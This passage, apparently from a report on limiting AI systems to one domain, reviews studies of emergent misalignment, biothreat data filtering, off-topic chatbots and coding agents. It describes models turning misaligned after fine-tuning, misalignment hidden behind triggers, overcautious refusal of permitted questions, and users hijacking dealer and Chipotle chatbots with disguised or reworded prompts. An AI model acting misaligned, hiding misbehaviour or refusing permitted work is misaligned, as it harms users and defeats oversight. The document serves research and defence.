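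A model's pre-training data may also affect how far misalignment spreads between domains after fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this with small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks, each of which had a misaligned variant. The researchers raised the pre-training fraction for that variant from 32.5% to 100%, then briefly fine-tuned each model to misbehave on one task in one domain. When the task was hard, the effect in other domains rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the local effect, but when it was easy, raising the fraction made little difference. Repeating the experiment with large language models would be extremely expensive.

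If these findings hold for larger models, a model trained from scratch on one subject has some protection that a fine-tuned general model lacks. Mini-Enedina has no learned behaviour on money or politics for bad shaft calculations to corrupt. A general model fine-tuned on the same shaft problems would keep most of its other behaviour, which errors in those problems could affect.

### How common emergent misalignment is

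The original result came from a few models and a handful of questions, and another language model judged the answers. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* criticised this kind of measurement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a larger test in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items. For each dataset, they removed test items from the same domain, because a model trained on insecure code that writes more malware hasn't generalised very far.

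If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves on every item. A model that goes from misbehaving on 60% of items to 77% scores 0.425, because it has moved 17 of the 40 percentage points available.

The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. When the researchers trained the models on the same questions with good answers, the score stayed near zero. Ministral's score may be too high, because fine-tuning also made it less capable, and confused answers can look misaligned. Qwen3.8's score may be too low, because its unusual design caused the fine-tuning method to leave part of the network unchanged. A different method might have had more effect.

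Domingues and colleagues also found that the original eight questions miss a lot of misaligned behavior. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions across the eight models, but it raised the score for discrimination by 0.18. Deception increased in every model, though it was already common before fine-tuning. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset once and used two language models as judges, so the exact rankings are uncertain. Still, the large differences between models suggest that a company can't infer from GPT-4o's results whether its own model is safe or vulnerable.

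The misalignment seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues removed the measured misalignment from a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on just 200 good examples. Good examples from an unrelated subject could also work. But Jan Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that some common remedies only hide the problem. The treated models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained a trigger. An owner who fine-tunes a general model for one domain would therefore need to test it on unrelated questions, including some written in the style of the training data.

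## A language model trained without biothreat knowledge

Michaud and colleagues found that after they removed an unwanted skill from a trained network, a little more training often restored it. Developers can instead leave the subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, training language models with 6.9 billion weights on data that excluded text related to biological threats.

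This reverses the usual domain restriction, since the models were meant to know everything except one subject. The researchers were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't recall the copies or supervise their use, so any protection has to be in the weights.

### Choosing what to leave out

The models trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, which was too much for people to check by hand. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter instead. First, a program searches each document for terms from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the excluded subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and decides which to discard. The classifier helps because harmless documents, such as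 school textbooks and advice on washing hands, also contain words like "pathogen". The whole filter used less than 1% of the computation that went into training.

The researchers used the second stage sparingly. Their strong filter discarded everything the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part with more instructional and specialised text. Their weak filter did the same in the main part, but in the final part it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, and so discarded only 4.96%. Both filters probably removed a lot of harmless biology, since the researchers preferred discarding too much to missing dangerous material.

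O'Brien and colleagues then had to show that the knowledge was absent. The standard test, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so a model can do fairly well without knowing any biology. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer separately and so can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than guessing on that version.

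The same models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of 53 other academic subjects, everyday physics, common sense and following a passage of text. This is encouraging, though none of the models was very capable. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got about half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions right, and other open models of that size are better.

### Retraining on the excluded subject

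To test how long the effect of filtering would last, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the excluded subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers add after training. The likely reason is that retraining has to teach a filtered model the subject, while the later safeguards mostly suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, so retraining only has to undo the suppression.

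In a milder test, closer to what ordinary owners do, the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' scores on the excluded subject didn't change, while the safeguards added after training quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

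The model's resistance to deliberate retraining is more limited. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens of retraining is not much, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data. Building the WMDP collection, which also covers other subjects, cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute.

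Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of content than for others. Researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness almost anywhere. If so, filtering will be less effective at withholding knowledge of people, who appear in nearly every kind of text.

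### When the answer is in the context

The most important result for stability is that the filtered models did well on an open-book test of biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. An expert would know the answers, and a non-expert would find them hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Models received only the question in the closed-book version, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version.

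Suppose developers remove every document about cheese from a model's training data. If a customer asks which mould grows on the rind of a Camembert, the model can't answer reliably. If the customer also pastes in a page on cheesemaking that names the mould, the model can find the name and repeat it, because training on millions of documents about other subjects taught it to interpret questions and find answers in a passage. Its weights still contain nothing about cheese, so it won't be able to answer reliably in the next conversation without the page.

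Filtering the training data changes the model's weights so that it can only guess at biothreat questions when given no context, but it doesn't limit what the context can contain. The developers also wanted to preserve the model's ability to use a passage it is given. One of their tests of general ability, LAMBADA, measures whether a model can predict the last word of a passage that people can complete only after reading all of it. The filtered models kept this skill. Removing it might have prevented the open-book result, but few people would want a language model that couldn't follow a page of text.

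The weights still lacked the knowledge that the filter was meant to exclude, but a new input supplied it to the system. The training restriction was therefore not stable in the sense that matters for a safety argument. If an owner connected a search tool, the weights would not change, and an inspector who then repeated the closed-book test would get the same reassuring result.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model's ability to use information supplied in its input can be an advantage when a company keeps control of the model. The company could connect a database on the sensitive subject for approved researchers and leave it disconnected for everyone else. The protection would then depend on restricting the model's inputs and on how carefully the company chose its users. A second safeguard, added after training, made the filtered models much less able to use sensitive information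 in their input, but it did not withstand every combined test.

### Whether reading is enough

Answering a question from an abstract requires much less than expertise. The researchers chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract, so a good score mainly shows reading comprehension. An expert also knows which paper to look for, notices when a result is doubtful, and can do practical work that papers describe incompletely. Even the ordinary WMDP-Bio questions measure factual knowledge, not the ability to do practical work.

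O'Brien and colleagues add that if a model can find a passage with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model. This is a good reason to expect little extra danger from a single page that is easy to find. The argument is weaker when the useful information is spread over hundreds of papers, which a system may be able to collect and compare much faster than a person. It also applies only to misuse. If a safety argument relies on the system itself lacking some knowledge, people's access to the same information doesn't support it, because the system can now look that information up.

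Language models trained only on old text allow a test of how far context can replace training when a model lacks a skill. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. That text contains no computer programs. The researchers showed such models a few short Python programs, then asked them to write others, with 100 attempts at each problem.

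The old-text models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the modern web. Their correct answers were all one-line programs or slight changes to the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The talkie model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which suggests that it understood the idea of reversing an operation. Performance improved slowly as the models grew. The examples therefore taught the models a little programming, but much less than a passage can provide when the answer is a single fact.

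Retraining had a larger effect. The model card *talkie-1930-coder* reports that the 1930 model solved 4.48% of 446 software tasks after fine-tuning on 100,000 records of an agent working on software problems. Featherless AI's *talkie web coder* reports 5.75% for the version trained on the modern web, also after fine-tuning on software work. The reported margins of error are 0.69 and 1.04 percentage points, so the two models may be about equally good. Both scores are very low, and an easier test might reveal a larger difference. Still, the 1930 model started with essentially no knowledge of computers, and enough examples of software work seem to have closed most of the gap.

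### Keeping later facts out of old text

A date is hard to enforce as a boundary, even though it looks unusually clear. An earlier, smaller version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the larger one contains some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues attribute these leaks to documents with wrong dates and old books with modern introductions or footnotes. They also found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserted modern facts.

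Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran into similar problems when they trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on text from 1700 to 1913. Scanned books contain library stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' names. An earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues wrote rules to remove such material, but say removing all of it remains difficult.

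Turning the finished model into an assistant can reintroduce what the filter removed. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge talkie's answers during training, and the smaller version ended up writing in the style of internet lists. Luo's team took the answers in its fine-tuning data from old documents and rejected any answer containing a word that was neither in the source passage nor on a short list of common words. This method is much stricter than ordinary fine-tuning, in which developers often use a stronger general model to write or grade the examples.

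The stricter method seems to have worked fairly well. Models trained on old text predicted descriptions of events after their cutoff dates less well than descriptions of earlier events, while a modern model predicted both about equally well. But the 1913 model answered only 43.3% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Some of that gap comes from the questions' modern content and from the 1913 model's much smaller training set, much of which was badly scanned. An owner who needed a good general assistant would still choose the modern model.

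### Filtering words instead of documents

Discarding whole documents wastes useful text. An article about water-saving farms may mention food poisoning in one sentence, and a document-level filter has to keep or discard the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, which is closely related.

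They first labelled a sample of text with a sparse autoencoder, then trained a smaller classifier to label the rest. They handled the medical tokens it found in one of two ways. Masking leaves the tokens visible to the model but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Token filtering and document filtering both became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

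Removal was the hardest of the three methods to undo. Restoring normal performance on medical text took 13 times as much retraining data after removal as it did for a model whose medical knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after training. It took three times as much after masking and one and a half times as much after document filtering. Masking may be weaker than removal partly because the model still reads the medical words while it learns to predict the text around them.

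The filtered models still answered medical questions, and one stated that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Given the same training to decline such questions, the model with medical tokens removed declined about twice as often as the ordinary one. It could apparently recognise a subject it had never learned, which is useful for a restricted system. But filtered models were much worse at distinguishing between two medical specialties, so developers couldn't easily have allowed questions on neurology while refusing those on infectious disease.

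### Putting knowledge in removable parts

With filtering, a developer needs a separate training run for each version of a model with different knowledge. Some researchers have instead tried to confine knowledge of a subject to one part of the network during training, so that they can remove that part afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which training on documents labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject changes only a small reserved set of weights, which the developers set to zero after training.

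The test used a model with 254 million weights trained on the English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. After the reserved part was removed, it took 92 million tokens of retraining on biology to restore the model's normal performance in the subject. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed the same amount. A model that was trained normally and then given further training meant to make it forget biology needed only 13 million. The method required about 5% more computation.

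The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The reserved weights had already begun to specialise in Spanish, so they also absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled stories. A filter would have let all 144 million tokens into the training data as normal text.

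Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave language models separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After one training run, a developer can switch on any combination of these modules. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. When half the training data had no labels, the model with its modules off was as good at the excluded subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model was as good as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

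Roland and colleagues could also switch a module back on, restoring the model's knowledge of a subject to its normal level, by changing one setting from zero to one. This suits a company that wants to give approved virologists a more knowledgeable version, but it gives up the main advantage of restricting a model through training, which is that the restriction is hard to undo. An owner under commercial pressure could quickly widen the range of subjects the system covers. A public release without the modules would avoid this weakness because the people who downloaded it would have nothing to switch on.

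None of these methods controls what a model reads after training. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to take in new information from the context as readily as filtered models do. Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

### Traces and scattered hints

A model may learn something about a subject from very little text. OpenAI removed non-English web pages from the training data of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, but short pieces of French remained inside English pages. Rathi and Radford recall that users could still get basic French from the model by putting suitable text in its context. The context brought out what the model had already learned from those pieces, whereas in the open-book test the passage itself contained the answer.

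A model can also infer facts after filtering, even if no single remaining document states them. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, which the training data identified only by a number. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. In another experiment, models trained on the results of single coin tosses could report whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden facts were more complicated.

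This is a problem for filters that look for documents about a subject, because a distance between two cities doesn't appear to identify either one. But the models already knew about Paris from earlier training, and used the hints only to work out which city the number stood for. A model that had never read about Paris could not have described it. A model also can't infer withheld facts that are contingent, in Drexler's sense, unless the remaining data determine them.

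It is still uncertain how the effect of filtering changes with scale. In experiments so far, filtering became more effective as models grew, but the largest models had only a few billion weights. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because much more capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few more given in the context. A developer who reuses a filtered dataset for a stronger model would therefore have to test the new model, even if the old one had passed every test.

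## Chatbots limited to one topic

In December 2023, people found that the chatbot on a California car dealer's website would help with more than cars. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* describes screenshots in which the chatbot at Chevrolet of Watsonville wrote Python code for the equations of fluid flow and appeared to recommend a Ford pickup. One user got it to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar. The dealer took the chatbot down.

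Fullpath, the company that made the chatbot, had reportedly adapted ChatGPT for car sales and connected it to dealers' systems. The limit to cars was therefore an action restriction on a general-purpose model. The chatbot could still program and was only supposed to decline, unlike a model trained without biothreat text, which lacks knowledge of biothreats. Fullpath could tighten the restriction quickly. When The Autopian tried the company's chatbots at other dealers about a day after the story spread, they refused every question unrelated to cars.

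Keeping the chatbot on topic wouldn't have prevented it from agreeing to sell a Tahoe for one dollar, because selling Chevrolets was its topic. Preventing that would have required a separate limit on what the chatbot could promise.

### Instructions, filters and further training

The easiest way to limit an assistant to one topic is to write instructions in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's message. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of BankHelper, which answers simple questions about bank accounts and card activation. Its system prompt describes this role, lists what the assistant may and may not do, and supplies sample answers and a standard refusal for everything else. A developer can write such a prompt in an afternoon and change it at any time. But the model receives the instructions in the same context as the user's text,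 and it can follow that text instead of the instructions.

A topic classifier is a separate program that checks whether a request or draft answer is on topic, and blocks it if not. Several security companies sell these classifiers as a service. Some classifiers use the text, while others are probes that use the model's internal activity, like the probes that recovered the Othello board. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues tried to restrict two small Llama models to science and technology questions. Written instructions were unreliable and often also made the models worse at answering permitted questions. Probes distinguished permitted from forbidden questions with more than 90% accuracy when they used the most informative layers.

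Developers can also train the model further on examples that pair permitted requests with good answers and other requests with refusals. This changes the model's weights, so the restriction no longer depends only on instructions in the prompt, which a user's message can conflict with.

### How well written instructions work

To test instructions on a large scale, Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a travel-booking service and a human-resources helper. They gave each assistant 50 questions on its own topic. They also used 3,351 off-topic questions from a standard academic test, covering subjects such as astronomy and law. A language model reworded each off-topic question to look like part of the assistant's normal work, though a person could still easily see that it was off topic.

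Their score rewards an assistant for answering the right questions as well as for refusing the wrong ones. Let A be the percentage of on-topic questions it accepts, P the percentage of plain off-topic questions it refuses, and D the percentage of disguised ones it refuses. Then

R = (P + D) / 2

score = 2AR / (A + R).

GPT-5 accepted 99.05% of on-topic questions. It refused 98.38% of the plain off-topic questions and 63.35% of the disguised ones. R, the average of the two refusal rates, is 80.87, so the score is 2 × 99.05 × 80.87 / (99.05 + 80.87), or 89.04. An assistant that answered everything or refused everything would score 0.

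The researchers tested 20 open-weight models and six closed ones. These are some of the results in English.

| Model | On-topic accepted (%) | Plain off-topic refused (%) | Disguised off-topic refused (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Qwen-3 30B (reasoning version) | 82.10 | 99.52 | 93.10 | 88.64 |
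| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52 | 25.47 | 1.62 | 23.84 |

GPT-5 scored 89 but still answered more than a third of the disguised questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the opposite problem, refusing most disguised questions and answering nearly all the plain ones. A model's type also doesn't reliably predict its score. The reasoning version of Qwen-3 30B beat the ordinary version by more than 23 points, but Qwen-3 32B scored 71.61 without reasoning and 34.17 with it.

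All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better on the same questions, but a high score wouldn't prove that a model stays on topic. Lei and colleagues reworked an off-topic question further and got both GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer it. They withheld the details of the method.

The instructions mattered a lot. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of plain off-topic questions when given only the first paragraph of each system prompt. With six paragraphs it refused 85%, but with all eight it refused 71%. An owner who keeps adding rules may weaken the earlier ones without noticing.

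### After one off-topic answer

A restriction that works on the first message may fail later in the same conversation. Lei and colleagues tested this with the human-resources assistant by asking a disguised off-topic question that the model had previously answered, then asking another off-topic question. Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.60% of plain off-topic questions at the start of a conversation, but only 52.99% after it had answered a disguised one. Its refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 68.92% to 2.79%.

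Refusal rates fell less in other models. Gemma-3 27B still refused nearly all plain questions, although its refusals of disguised ones fell from 74.16% to 23.28%. The model, instructions and tools stayed the same, and the only new input was one exchange. Refusals probably declined because the first off-topic answer stays in the context and serves as an example of how the assistant behaves.

The researchers tested two reminders, each added after the user's message. One told the model to go back to its system prompt before deciding whether to answer, and the other told it to reduce the question to its simplest form first. The first reminder raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 53.92 to 94.99, with almost no loss of on-topic answers. But it cut Gemma-3 27B's acceptance of on-topic questions from 73.71% to 37.14%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 96.67% to 56.57%. A bank whose chatbot refused almost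 half of its customers' banking questions would probably remove the reminder, even if it blocked off-topic questions well.

Models can also refuse questions that nobody meant to exclude. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models simple questions, first without tools and then with a related tool that the question didn't require. The overall share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer without tools, but when it had a weather-lookup tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Its share of correct answers fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, even though it rarely used the tools.

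The effect varied greatly between models, and Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question with the tool available. Adding a sentence about scope to the instructions brought Flash-Lite back up to 64.4%. So a new tool can narrow what a chatbot will answer, though one would expect the opposite. Whether the scope widens or narrows, the boundary depends on how a particular model interprets everything in its context, and the owner controls only part of that context.

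### Training a model to fail outside its topic

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared instructions with methods that work inside the model, including Circuit Breakers, which other researchers had designed to stop models from producing dangerous content. Circuit Breakers trains a model so that its internal activity on unwanted requests no longer resembles what it was before, while its activity on permitted requests stays the same. The model then responds to unwanted requests with broken text instead of a competent answer.

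The researchers restricted a version of Mistral 7B to several text tasks, such as summarising and writing stories, in one experiment, and to mathematics and programming in another. In each case, they trained the model to refuse the other group of tasks, then tested it on kinds of request that appeared in neither group. The table gives the share of these unfamiliar requests that the model refused.

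| Method | Text assistant | Mathematics and programming assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 42% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning on answers and refusals | 28% | 52% |
| Circuit Breakers | 79% | 96% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 91% | 93% |

The fine-tuned text assistant refused 95% of requests of the kinds it had trained on, but only 28% of requests of unfamiliar kinds. A developer who tested it only on familiar kinds would have thought the restriction nearly complete. Fine-tuning did much better when the training data contained many kinds of refused request, and Yunis and colleagues recommend it in that case. Circuit Breakers worked better with few kinds, but it was hard to set up, and small changes to the training could have large effects. In these two experiments, Circuit Breakers and the instructions alone each refused between 10% and 16% of permitted requests. The classifier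 refused 19% of permitted requests to the text assistant and 4% to the other assistant.

Fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity mainly towards the end of a request, while Circuit Breakers changed it throughout. The researchers think this may be why Circuit Breakers was more resistant to prompts designed to get around it.

Fine-tuning worked much less well for Lei and colleagues. They trained two models on 2,000 questions for ten assistants, which were supposed to answer half the questions and refuse the other half. After training, Qwen-3 4B refused only 2.91% of plain off-topic questions, down from 59.57%. The task was harder because one model had to work out the limits of many different assistants from their instructions, whereas Yunis and colleagues trained each model for one fixed set of tasks. This may explain the difference, but the training methods also differed in other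 ways.

The experiments with biothreat knowledge showed that even harmless fine-tuning can undo safeguards added after training. A company that trains its chatbot to stay on topic and later fine-tunes it on new product manuals should therefore test the restriction again.

### A guarantee about single answers

No test can cover every prompt that a user might write. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* proposes a mathematical guarantee that holds for all of them. The method uses two models. A general model L receives the prompt x and writes an answer y. A much smaller guide model G, trained from scratch on the permitted topic alone, then calculates how likely it would have been to write y itself, without seeing the prompt. The system releases the answer only if

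L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and k is a setting that makes the test stricter or looser. If the answer fails, L tries again, up to T times in total, and after that the system declines to answer.

An attacker may find a prompt that makes L almost certain to write a particular off-topic answer. But G never receives the prompt, so the attacker can't use it to make G consider that answer more likely. If L(y|x) is above the limit, the system withholds the answer. If it is below the limit, L was unlikely to write the answer in the first place. The probability that the system outputs y is therefore at most

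T · 2^(kN) · G(y),

whatever the prompt.

For example, suppose L writes a ten-token answer, giving each token a probability of 0.1. G might give each token a probability of 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it is off topic. Suppose also that k is 2, so L's probability may be at most four times G's for each token, and that L gets one try. The on-topic answer passes because its ratio is 2, and the off-topic answer fails because its ratio is 10. No prompt can raise the probability of that off-topic answer above (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion.

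A strict test also rejects some good answers. In an experiment with medical questions, the general model scored 73.4% on its own. Capping the probability of each off-topic answer in the test set at one in 100,000 reduced the score to 66.7%, and capping it at one in 10 billion reduced it to 47.7%.

The guarantee is also narrow because it limits the probability of each off-topic answer separately, which does little to limit the probability of going off topic at all. A chatbot could explain how to write a Python program in a vast number of ways, and even if each one is extremely unlikely, their combined probability may be large. Nobody can list every off-topic answer, so the researchers calculate the limit for a sample of them.

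They give the example of a company that handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic answer from such a sample per year. They suggest a limit of about one in a billion, which, at about 315 million requests a year, allows a particular answer to appear about 0.3 times a year on average. If the sample contained 1,000 different answers, however, the same limit would allow up to about 315 off-topic answers a year. The true number would probably be far lower, since few prompts come near the worst case, but the certificate doesn't prove that.

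G does not use the prompt, which causes another problem. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about filing tax returns, so a tax chatbot might also release it to someone who asks how often to shower. The paper suggests training the general model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

The limit applies to any prompt, so it still holds if the owner adds search results or customers' documents to the context. The formula for the limit doesn't contain L, so the owner could replace the general model with a stronger one and keep the same certificate. But to add a topic, the owner would have to retrain G or loosen the test, and then calculate new limits.

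### What a 99 percent refusal rate means

Fullpath's chief executive defended the Chevrolet chatbot in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (Horwitz, 2023), writing that people made 3,000 attempts to get silly answers from it and 99% of them failed. About 30 succeeded, which was enough to make the story famous. At the same rate, a million off-topic requests would produce 10,000 answers. At GPT-5's refusal rate for disguised questions in *OffTopicEval*, they would produce about 366,500.

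An average rate can also hide differences between users. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a wording that works once will often work again, and people share it. The 99% figure then applies to people who are still guessing, while those who have a working wording may succeed almost every time.

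Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* recounts how developers noticed in March 2026 that Pepper, the chatbot that takes orders for the restaurant chain Chipotle, would write code. One of them worked out how to reach it without the website, and another, Rob Dezendorf, connected it to a programming tool and published instructions for doing the same with other companies' chatbots. Chipotle then changed the system to block this. Pepper dates from 2020, when an ordering bot could hardly have written useful Python, so a later upgrade presumably gave it a general-purpose model.

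For Chipotle this was mainly a business problem. One lawyer told Gizmodo that it was a bit like taking too many free samples at a supermarket, and a law professor thought it had little effect on the company's costs. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) says the episode was a minor embarrassment at most, and that the serious failures are those involving prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. A company may also have legal reasons to keep its bot on topic, because some laws exempt bots limited to one topic.

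An off-topic answer adds little danger if the user could have got it from any public chatbot. Writing ten thousand free Python scripts, for example, costs the company money but is unlikely to harm anyone. When the topic restriction fails, the general model's training to refuse harmful requests usually remains in place, although fine-tuning can weaken it, as happened in the experiments with mathematics training.

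The same failure rate matters more when people rely on the answers. The Information found that a chatbot at Glean, which sells AI search, gave medical and legal advice about an injured party guest. Another at AutoRabit, which helps developers manage code, answered a question about magic mushrooms by recommending a smaller dose for first-time users. The failure rate matters even more when a chatbot can take actions, such as issuing refunds or opening customer records. Those actions need limits that hold even when the chatbot goes off topic, such as a maximum refund or an identity check run by ordinary software.

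If a single answer could cause a catastrophe, a refusal rate of 99% or even 99.99% would be far too low. A general-purpose model restricted to one topic keeps its other abilities, so its owner can argue only that it will rarely use them. That argument weakens as the chatbot becomes popular, because at the same refusal rate, ten times as many off-topic requests will produce about ten times as many off-topic answers.

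## Coding agents used for general work

The car dealer wanted a chatbot that talked only about cars. Companies that sold AI coding agents had less reason to keep them on topic, since a customer who also used the agent to plan a holiday still paid for it. Little besides their names limited these products to programming, and companies renamed some of them within a year.

### From programming tool to office product

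Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited preview on 24 February 2025. The software developer Willison (2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*) recorded the launch that day, though some later press articles date it to 2024. Anthropic's launch announcement called it "a command line tool for agentic coding" for developers with engineering tasks to delegate (quoted in nihaljn, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*).

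Users soon began using Claude Code for tasks other than programming. Boris Cherny, who leads the product at Anthropic, had seen people use it for holiday research and slide decks, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, reports that people with no programming background used it to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants.

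Anthropic then renamed its developer kit, a set of components that other companies can use to build their own agents. The *Migration guide* says the Claude Code SDK became the Claude Agent SDK because it could support agents "beyond coding tasks". Anthropic published its introduction to the renamed kit on 29 September 2025. The kit contains the software that runs Claude Code, including file operations, code execution and web search, and Anthropic suggested using it for legal, financial and marketing agents.

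Anthropic released its office product, Cowork, on 12 January 2026. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) says that the company had expected developers to use Claude Code for coding, and that they quickly began using it for "almost everything else". Cowork lets a user give Claude access to a folder and ask it, for example, to sort downloads or turn receipts into a spreadsheet. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reports that Cowork uses the same architecture as Claude Code. Cherny told Nolan that the team built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. Even allowing for that help, the short time suggests that the underlying agent needed few changes.

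Anthropic also quickly opened Cowork to more people. At first, only subscribers paying at least $100 a month could use it, and only on a Mac. Anthropic extended it to $20 subscribers after four days, to company plans a week later, and to Windows users on 10 February.

OpenAI launched its own coding agent, Codex, in May 2025. It was initially more restricted than Claude Code because it ran on a separate computer in the cloud and OpenAI cut off its internet access during tasks. In June 2025, OpenAI let users turn on internet access, which stayed off by default. People also used Codex for work other than programming, such as the forecasting experiment by Wang and colleagues.

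### Why a command line was enough

In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) calls Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. Its underlying model was general-purpose from the start, and the tool connected that model to a command line, where a computer runs instructions typed as text.

In a coding agent, a model reads the user's request and writes a command. Software on the user's computer runs the command and adds the output to the model's context, and the model then writes the next command. To fix a bug, the model might list a project's files, open one, change a line and run the tests. With the same software, it might organise holiday photos by listing the files, reading the date stored in each, and writing a short program that renames them.

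A command line can also open web pages and start other programs. In the talk *Claude Agent SDK*, Anthropic engineer Shihipar (2025) credits this access to files and commands with making agents more adaptable. Anthropic couldn't easily have removed this breadth, because programmers need it to download other people's code, query databases and start servers. Even a short list of permitted programming commands would probably have included one that runs any program the model writes, and that program could do almost anything.

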